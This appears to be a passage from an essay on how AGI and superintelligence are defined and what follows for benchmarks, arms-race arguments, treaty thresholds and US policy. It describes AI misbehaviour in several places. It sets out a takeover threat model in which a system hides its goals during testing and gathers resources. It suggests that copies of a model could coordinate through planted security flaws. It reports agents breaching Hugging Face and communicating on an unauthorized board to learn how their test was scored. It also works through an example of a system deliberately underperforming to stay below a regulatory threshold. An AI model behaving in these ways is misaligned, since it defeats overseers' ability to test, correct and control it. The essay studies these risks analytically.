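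Lean also checks only the statement it receives. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does contain a solution. OpenAI has also claimed to have proved part of another famous problem, about Yang–Mills theory in physics. Outsiders can't grade that 1,147-page proof because OpenAI is keeping it private while a committee of physicists decides what to do with it.

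An examiner's choice of problems can change the score just as much. Many Erdős problems were obscure and turned out to be easy once somebody tried them, so a system could solve dozens without doing anything remarkable. Bloom's selection deals with this, but he calls his choice "a very personal and subjective judgement". Seven of the problems he chose are about Sidon sets, sets of whole numbers in which every pair has a different sum. One new idea about these sets might solve several of them and raise the score by up to 10 points.

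The list of problems should also be set before the system tries them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave its unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts that it considered significant enough. The manuscripts overlap, and experts have not checked many of them, so dividing 722 by 4,000 does not give a success rate.

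The budget affects the score too. The official run with Astra cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solved problem. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. Epoch's software underestimated Astra's prices, so attempts could run well past the $300 limit, and in one, Astra solved the 1931 problem for $405. Adamczewski and Bloom did not count that solution because it was over the limit. With a $500 limit, the score would have been 4% instead of 3%. Seventy-two hours of a mathematician's time costs much more than $300, so a comparison with human teams would need a larger budget or a reason for the smaller one.

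Even a perfect score would apply only to mathematics, and mostly to the parts that Erdős and Bloom like. Astra's record is a reason for caution about generalizing to other subjects. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September Astra had the highest score on Epoch's mathematics index, 170, but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on the software engineering index, 164 to 167. In biology or medicine, a new idea often needs an experiment that takes months, and faster thinking doesn't shorten the experiment.

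There is also some doubt about what kind of ability the solutions show. Bloom thinks the model solved the unit distance problem because it combined "superhuman levels of patience with familiarity with a vast array of technical machinery", as quoted in The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives the impression, based on mathematicians' comments up to August, that AI's insights were all of a kind people regularly have. That need not count against a system, since a researcher who never tired and knew every technique would be superhuman in an ordinary sense. But these accounts suggest an advantage in effort and breadth, which might not meet a definition based on depth of insight.

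### Whether discovery needs memory

The argument that self-contained exam questions don't require memory also applies to open problems, if each attempt fits into what the system can retain while it works. Astra's longest successful attempt took 84 hours. Its software included a persistent memory, but agents with that software did no better on an earlier set of open conjectures than agents with only basic tools. There is little evidence so far that solving separate problems requires memory from one problem to the next.

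The case for memory is stronger for a long programme of research. Einstein spent eight years on general relativity, and the failures of one year shaped what he tried in the next. Much of a researcher's skill is in deciding what to ask. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their test leaves this out, and they cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who sees research as mainly a search for the simplest case that nobody yet understands. A system probably could not do that well if it lost track of what it had already understood. Epoch AI also has a test in which models play a long strategy game repeatedly, and the models have improved little or not at all with practice.

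Published literature can serve as a memory for finished theorems. If Astra proves one, people can publish it, and the next model can learn it in training. Astra disproved one of the Erdős conjectures in six separate attempts, with three distinct arguments, and starting over each time did it no harm. The literature is less useful for passing on dead ends and half-formed ideas, because researchers rarely publish them. Relying on it also makes the achievement partly human, because people choose what to keep and they train the next model.

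How much memory matters depends on whether a superintelligence must outdo every individual or humanity as a whole. A system that forgot each problem after solving it could conceivably still outdo every individual at solving set problems. It would have much more trouble outdoing humanity over ten years, because people would spend the tenth year using what they had learned in the first nine.

An examiner could test this by giving a system the seven Sidon problems in sequence twice, keeping its notes in one run and wiping them in the other. Both runs might well score zero on problems this hard, so the sequence should begin with easier questions about the same sets.

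## What the definition changes in arguments about an AI arms race

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Once a government funds such a program, the definition of AGI determines what the engineers have to build and when they can stop. Rival governments will also use some definition, perhaps a different one, to decide when to be alarmed.

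### The Commission's definition

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) made the recommendation in a chapter of its annual report, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). It wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders, which requires suppliers to fill them before other orders.

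The Commission's report defines AGI as systems that at least equal people in every cognitive domain and also outdo "the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that matched a competent person in every domain would meet the first half of this definition. To meet the second half, it would have to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best poet at poetry, which is close to what most people mean by superintelligence. In one respect this is even stricter than Bostrom's definition, which requires superiority in "practically every field" rather than at every task. If the Commission's definition is taken literally, the race to AGI it recommended is a race to superintelligence.

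The recommendation includes no test for deciding whether the programme has succeeded. The Manhattan Project didn't need one, because the test explosion in July 1945 showed that the bomb worked. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, also mentioned the Apollo programme in an interview with Axios (2025), and nobody needed a definition to know when astronauts had reached the Moon. Somebody would have to declare that an AGI programme had succeeded, and the arguments over GPT-6 Astra suggest that others would dispute the claim.

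Suppose an American system scores 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test battery. It is AGI by their definition, because it matches a well-educated adult, but it may be far from AGI by the Commission's definition, and Congress would keep funding the race. A Chinese official who used the first definition might conclude that China had already lost.

### Why arriving first might be decisive

The Commission argues that a country that leads in technologies with first-mover advantages will shift the balance of power in its favour. Kuiken told Axios that he would rather the US government had AGI than the Chinese government did, and that Americans should expect to be surprised by how advanced China is.

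Rendall and colleagues summarize a more detailed case that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made in June 2024. He wanted the United States to compete hard, partly for the sake of safety. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of that time to make its systems safe, then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime. He feared that if a dictatorship got superintelligence first, its rule might become permanent.

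These arguments assume that a fairly small lead can become decisive, which depends on how AI improves. Suppose two countries follow the same path, with one six months behind the other. If ability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. But if AI takes over AI research, a more capable system might improve faster. In one simple model, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square of ability $A$:

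$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A(t) = \frac{1}{k(T-t)}$$

Here $k$ is a constant and $T$ is the date at which ability would become infinite. In reality, something would slow the growth before then. If the follower is behind by a time $\tau$, the leader's advantage is

$$\frac{A_{\text{leader}}}{A_{\text{follower}}} = 1 + \frac{\tau}{T-t}$$

If the follower stays six months behind, the leader is 1.25 times as capable two years before $T$ and 7 times as capable one month before it.

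The important threshold in this model is AI's ability to do AI research, which it could reach without matching people at everything. Growth might also stay much slower. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production, and others who think espionage would soon erase any lead.

An advantage in ability would also have to become military power. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two levels of such power. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could overpower its rivals in most conflicts, for example by destroying their infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but their nuclear deterrent would remain intact. With a "strategic monopoly", it could overcome the deterrent too, perhaps by locating every nuclear submarine. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence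 could achieve this, because rivals would take countermeasures.

### Being overtaken by a rival

Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States might lose the race, that the race might cause a war, and that people might lose control of the system that wins.

A rival could overtake the United States without building a system whose memory lasts from one day to the next. A model that finds flaws in power station software can be dangerous even if it retains no record of each flaw after writing the attack, because intelligence services have plenty of staff to keep the records and choose the targets. The same applies to much of weapons design. High scores in the right subjects could be enough, and the system wouldn't need any goals of its own. Automating a long research programme is more demanding, because somebody or something has to learn from failed experiments.

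China may also feel compelled to join a race to superintelligence if American officials keep announcing one. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing now, at least judging by its public behaviour. They don't see the secrecy or the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and note that the United States allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair, told Axios that he worried more about the United States being complacent while China surged ahead. China's public statements can't refute him, because China wouldn't disclose a secret programme. The Commission also notes that China got the atomic bomb in 1964 through a national initiative, Project 596. But in the same chapter, it puts the United States ahead in AI models and total computing power. The case for urgency therefore rests more on what China might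 do than on what the Commission found it doing.

### Starting a war

A race could make war more likely long before anyone has AGI. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to decide, and a state that fears losing its missiles might automate the decision to launch them. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for this.

Uncertainty about the other side's AI is another danger. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. A model that Fearon published in 1995 shows why this matters. Two countries dispute something worth 1. Country A thinks it would win a war with probability $p_A$, while country B thinks A would win with probability $p_B$. War would cost them $c_A$ and $c_B$. A will accept any share of at least $p_A - c_A$, and B will give up at most $p_B + c_B$, so a peaceful deal is possible only if

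$$p_A - p_B \le c_A + c_B$$

Suppose war would lose each country the equivalent of 0.1 of what is in dispute. If both think they are equally likely to win, any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better than war for both. If A believes its new AI has raised its chance of winning to 75%, but B still thinks it is 50%, A will demand at least 0.65 and B will offer at most 0.6. They may fight even though both would have preferred a deal if they had agreed about the AI. Independent test results could help them agree, but only if both sides believed the tests measured something relevant to war.

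States may also attack a rival because they fear its future power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. A government that expected its rival to gain a strategic monopoly within months might consider similar measures.

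This danger doesn't require the AI to have memory, situational awareness or lasting goals. It doesn't even require a capable system, since a false belief that a rival has one could be enough. A company that announces AGI for publicity might therefore cause alarm abroad even if its own engineers don't believe the claim.

Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that such a war would happen. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so either would take an extreme risk by attacking the other's data centres. Rendall and colleagues consider an attack more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. A race would also add to tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

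### Losing control

The third danger comes from the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. Developers can reward a system for behaving well in training without knowing why it behaves that way. In new circumstances, its behaviour may serve some other goal. The system wouldn't have to be conscious or hostile to cause harm. Stephen Hawking compared it to an engineer who floods an anthill while building a hydroelectric dam, without any malice toward the ants.

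Many of these arguments have roughly the following form:

1. The system has a goal that outlasts its current task.
2. It works out that people might switch it off or change its goal.
3. It behaves well when it recognizes that people are testing it.
4. Over days or weeks it gathers resources, copies itself or gains influence, continuing each day from where it stopped.
5. It is capable enough to succeed when people try to stop it.

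High scores are mainly evidence for the last step. The earlier steps require a lasting goal, situational awareness and some way to continue a plan. A system that answers one question and then retains nothing could give a terrible answer, but it couldn't spend the next month preparing to resist its developers.

| Danger | High scores | Memory between sessions | Situational awareness | Lasting goals |
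|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being overtaken | Needed in some fields | Helpful, but staff can keep records | Hardly needed | Not needed, since people choose the goals |
| Starting a war | Not needed if rivals fear the system | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Losing control | Needed for a large-scale takeover | Needed for many long plans | Needed to evade supervision | Needed in many versions |

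Forgetting gives less protection than the table might suggest, because fixed weights can preserve a goal. If training leaves a model with a tendency to avoid being switched off, every session of every copy starts with that tendency. One copy might leave a security flaw in a company's software, and another might find and use it weeks later without any memory of the first. The plan would continue because the flaw served as a record of it.

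Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. It would be hard to justify ignoring that opinion or treating it as a measurement of the risk.

### Adding memory to a capable model

A critic could object that the distinction hardly matters, because people will add memory and tools to any model worth improving. This forecast is reasonable, since businesses want assistants that remember their clients, and neither side in a race would want to leave out a useful component.

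An incident at OpenAI shows that agents may also find ways to share information without permission. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Their goal came from the test, and the board gave them a shared memory while the test lasted. OpenAI lost control of what they were doing even though they were not generally superintelligent and apparently had no goal beyond the test.

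The incident is strong evidence that starting each session from scratch doesn't make a system safe, but weaker evidence that such a system could carry out a plan lasting months.

Adding notes also doesn't guarantee that a system will use them well, as GPT-5.4's results on Continual Learning Bench showed. People can read and delete notes written in ordinary language, which they can't easily do with goals that training has built into the weights. The lack of continuity may give people extra time and something useful to monitor, but it doesn't remove the danger. Developers should retest a system whenever they add memory or tools, even if the underlying model is unchanged.

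### Whether AGI is the wrong threshold

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches one well-educated adult, and every large country already has millions of such adults. AGI's strategic value would come from running many copies, or from unusual strength in a few subjects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect national power to depend on the ability of AI systems and the number of chips available to run them. If two countries both have AGI, but one can run 10 million copies and the other 100,000, it would be misleading to call the race a draw.

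*Superintelligence Strategy* focuses on superintelligence and on specific dangers, such as bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure. A model could be extremely useful to a terrorist designing a virus while still failing at ordinary office work, so watching only for AGI would miss that danger.

Similarly, *A Definition of AGI* by Hendrycks and colleagues lists several types of "strategically relevant AI" that could arrive before or after AGI. The last column adds an assessment of whether each type needs continuity over time.

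| Type | What it can do | Need for continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Engineer and produce a new pathogen that could cause a pandemic | Little for the design, more for managing production |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure | Some during a long attack, though notes might do |
| Self-Sustaining AI | Operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence | Essential |
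| AGI | Match a well-educated adult | Essential for a full score on their battery |
| Recursive AI | Do all of AI research and development without people | Probably needed for long projects |
| Superintelligence | Greatly exceed people in virtually all domains of interest | Depends on whether the domains include memory |
| Replacement AI | Do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply | Needed wherever a job depends on experience |

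Recursive AI matters most to the argument that a small lead will grow, and Self-Sustaining AI to the argument about losing control. Either type could emerge before or after an AI scores 100%, so a government that watched only the total score might not notice it.

But specific capabilities can't entirely replace a general threshold. A list of them covers only dangers that somebody has thought of, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mention weapons that nobody can foresee today. A system with broad abilities could also combine biology, persuasion and programming in a way that separate tests would miss. It seems sensible to use specific capabilities for the dangers people already understand and broad tests as a warning about the rest.

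Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose managing the competition through a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain dominance, its rivals would sabotage its AI project, perhaps by secretly interfering with training at first and eventually by attacking the data centres. They think this threat would discourage states from trying. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and agreeing in advance on how a confrontation would escalate.

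Using a bid for dominance as the threshold avoids the question of what AGI is, but such a bid is equally hard to define. A large training run could be meant for a medical model or a weapons programme, and the two might look much the same from outside. If the two sides draw the line in different places, one may bomb a project that the other considered ordinary business.

### Two arguments against racing

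In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. The main reason to race is the belief that the winner will gain a decisive military advantage. If that is true, the loser has an overwhelming reason to stop the winner, even by force. A race also leaves less time for safety, and victory could threaten democracy at home by giving a few officials enormous power.

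They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which both sides do best by holding back if each can trust the other to do the same. The more familiar prisoner's dilemma is different because each side prefers to race whatever the other does. These invented payoffs to one country show the difference:

| Choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
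| Race, if winning is safe | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if winning is dangerous | 2 | 1 |

When winning is safe, racing always pays more, as in the prisoner's dilemma. When it is dangerous, racing pays more only if the rival races too. If the country thinks its rival will hold back with probability $q$, it should also hold back when

$$3q \ge 2q + (1-q), \quad \text{that is,} \quad q \ge \frac{1}{2}$$

An agreement with good inspections could raise $q$ above one half. But the agreement wouldn't help much if one government promised not to build AGI as the Commission defines it, while the other expected the first to stop at the level of a well-educated adult. Each could then keep its promise as it understood it and still believe that the other was cheating.

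In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would let a country completely dominate the losers. They also think racing would increase the risk of nuclear conflict and leave less time for research on controlling AI. They think cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, could secure most of the benefits at much lower risk. Both also wrote the 2026 paper with Rendall, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent support for the same conclusion.

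Together, these arguments make racing hard to defend. If the advantage is decisive, rivals may go to war to prevent it, and if it is not, there is less reason to take the risk. A defender can reply that the advantage may lie between these extremes. Subnuclear dominance would be very valuable, but perhaps not threatening enough for a rival to risk nuclear war. This seems to be the best reply, though it gives up the claim that the winner takes everything and doesn't address the danger of losing control.

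In reply to the worry about control, Kuiken said that there were risks, but that he would still choose American democracy over the Chinese government. That is a good reason to prefer an American system that people can control to a Chinese one, but not a reason to prefer an uncontrolled American system to no system at all.

Aschenbrenner's argument is more persuasive on this point, because he wanted the leader to spend part of its lead on safety. But the leader would have to be willing to slow down, and know when to do so and how far ahead it was. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would choose to slow down, since the Trump administration had shown little concern for alignment. They add that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume China would neither attack first nor resist an American safety regime in ways that caused unacceptable harm.

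### Thresholds that could trigger an agreement

An agreement to limit AI needs a threshold at which its rules take effect. Companies usually want high test scores so they can announce AGI, but if the threshold is based on those scores, a company that wants to avoid restrictions has a reason to score low.

| Trigger | How an inspector can check it | How a developer or system can stay below it | How it can be passed unnoticed |
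|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a broad battery | Give the system the tests | Fail some questions on purpose or test with poor software | Someone adds memory or tools after the test |
| Dangerous capability | Run realistic trials, such as an attack on a copy of a power grid | Hide the ability or refuse the task | Nobody tests for the relevant ability |
| Computing power used in training | Count chips, running time and electricity | Hide or divide the training | Better methods need less computing power |

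A system only slightly above the threshold can easily underperform enough to fall below it. Suppose the threshold is 90% and a system can score 93%. If it deliberately fails 4% of the questions it could answer, it scores about 89.3%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves the score by about one point, so an inspector would see nothing unusual. Because models can often recognize tests, the system might do this without the developer's knowledge.

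The developer could also lower the score by choosing an unfavourable harness, the software that connects the model to the test. The choice of harness alone could have put GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score above or below almost any threshold. An agreement would therefore have to require tests with the best available harness and let inspectors try to improve it.

Dangerous capabilities are closer to what an agreement is meant to prevent, but testing for them can create risks. A convincing test of whether a system can design a new virus might produce instructions for making one. Governments would also be reluctant to show a rival how well their systems attack computer networks. Passing such a test is good evidence that a system has the ability, but a system that has it may still fail because the inspectors used the wrong prompt.

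Unlike a test score, the computing power used to train a model doesn't fall if the model deliberately underperforms. Inspectors can also measure it before training ends, whereas they can test a finished system only once somebody could steal or copy it. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations has high-impact capabilities, which brings additional duties for its developer. If a chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, 10,000 chips would take about 29 days to reach that threshold. A project of this size is hard to hide if inspectors know where the chips are.

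However, a fixed limit becomes less useful as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every $h$ years, an ability that now takes $C_0$ operations will fall below a limit $L$ after

$$t = h \log_2\left(\frac{C_0}{L}\right)$$

If the training computation needed for an ability halves every year, an ability that takes $10^{26}$ operations today will fit under a limit of $10^{25}$ in about 3.3 years. Rendall and colleagues likewise expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence with widely available hardware. Limits on training computation are an especially poor way to detect new continuity, because adding persistent notes to a finished model uses no training computation.

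The most workable arrangement is probably to use computing power to decide which projects must report to inspectors, and test results to decide what restrictions apply. The parties would have to lower the computing limit over time and repeat the tests after important software changes. The arrangement would fail if they refused to admit inspectors, and Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether states would accept enough monitoring.

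### What governments now mean by "superintelligence"

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supported it. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This would do as a rough definition, but it gives no threshold for "significantly" and doesn't say whether "all humans" means each person separately or everyone working together. A ban on development also has to stop a project before there is a finished system to test, so a law based on the statement would need some earlier warning sign, such as computing power or abilities that usually appear first.

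The US government uses the word "superintelligence" very differently. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. On 29 September he signed an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most official communications. The order, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, gives the new term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" has in an existing law.

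That law, *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives set by people. A chess program or a navigation app that recommends a route would therefore count as superintelligence without having to pass a test or outperform a person.

On the same day, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement for companies that develop and deploy the most advanced AI models. Signatories are supposed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check the safeguards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in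 court.

Despite its name, the accord sets no threshold at which a system becomes superintelligent. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that it provides no common auditor or testing method, so two auditors could reach different verdicts on similar systems. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might eventually become law. The accord's strength is that it applies to dangerous frontier models now, before anyone decides whether they are AGI.

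China and the United States had meanwhile agreed to talk about AI. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). If the United States was already using "super intelligence" as Trump's order did a few days later, the two names mean the same thing, and the dialogue covers AI in general. A reader who took the American name literally could easily think the two countries had agreed to negotiate about machines that outperform all humans. The next exchange was due by November.

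Trump's order also required his science adviser to propose a federal definition of super intelligence within 60 days, by 28 November 2026. The proposal had to consider whether to change or replace the existing legal definition of AI. A separate "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Its deadline is therefore around the beginning of February 2027.

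A law that prohibited superintelligence would prohibit navigation apps if Congress used the definition in Trump's order, but would cover almost nothing that federal agencies now call super intelligence if it used the one in the 2025 statement. Negotiators could avoid this confusion by specifying in an agreement which abilities or how much computing power it limits, in terms that both Chinese and American inspectors could check.
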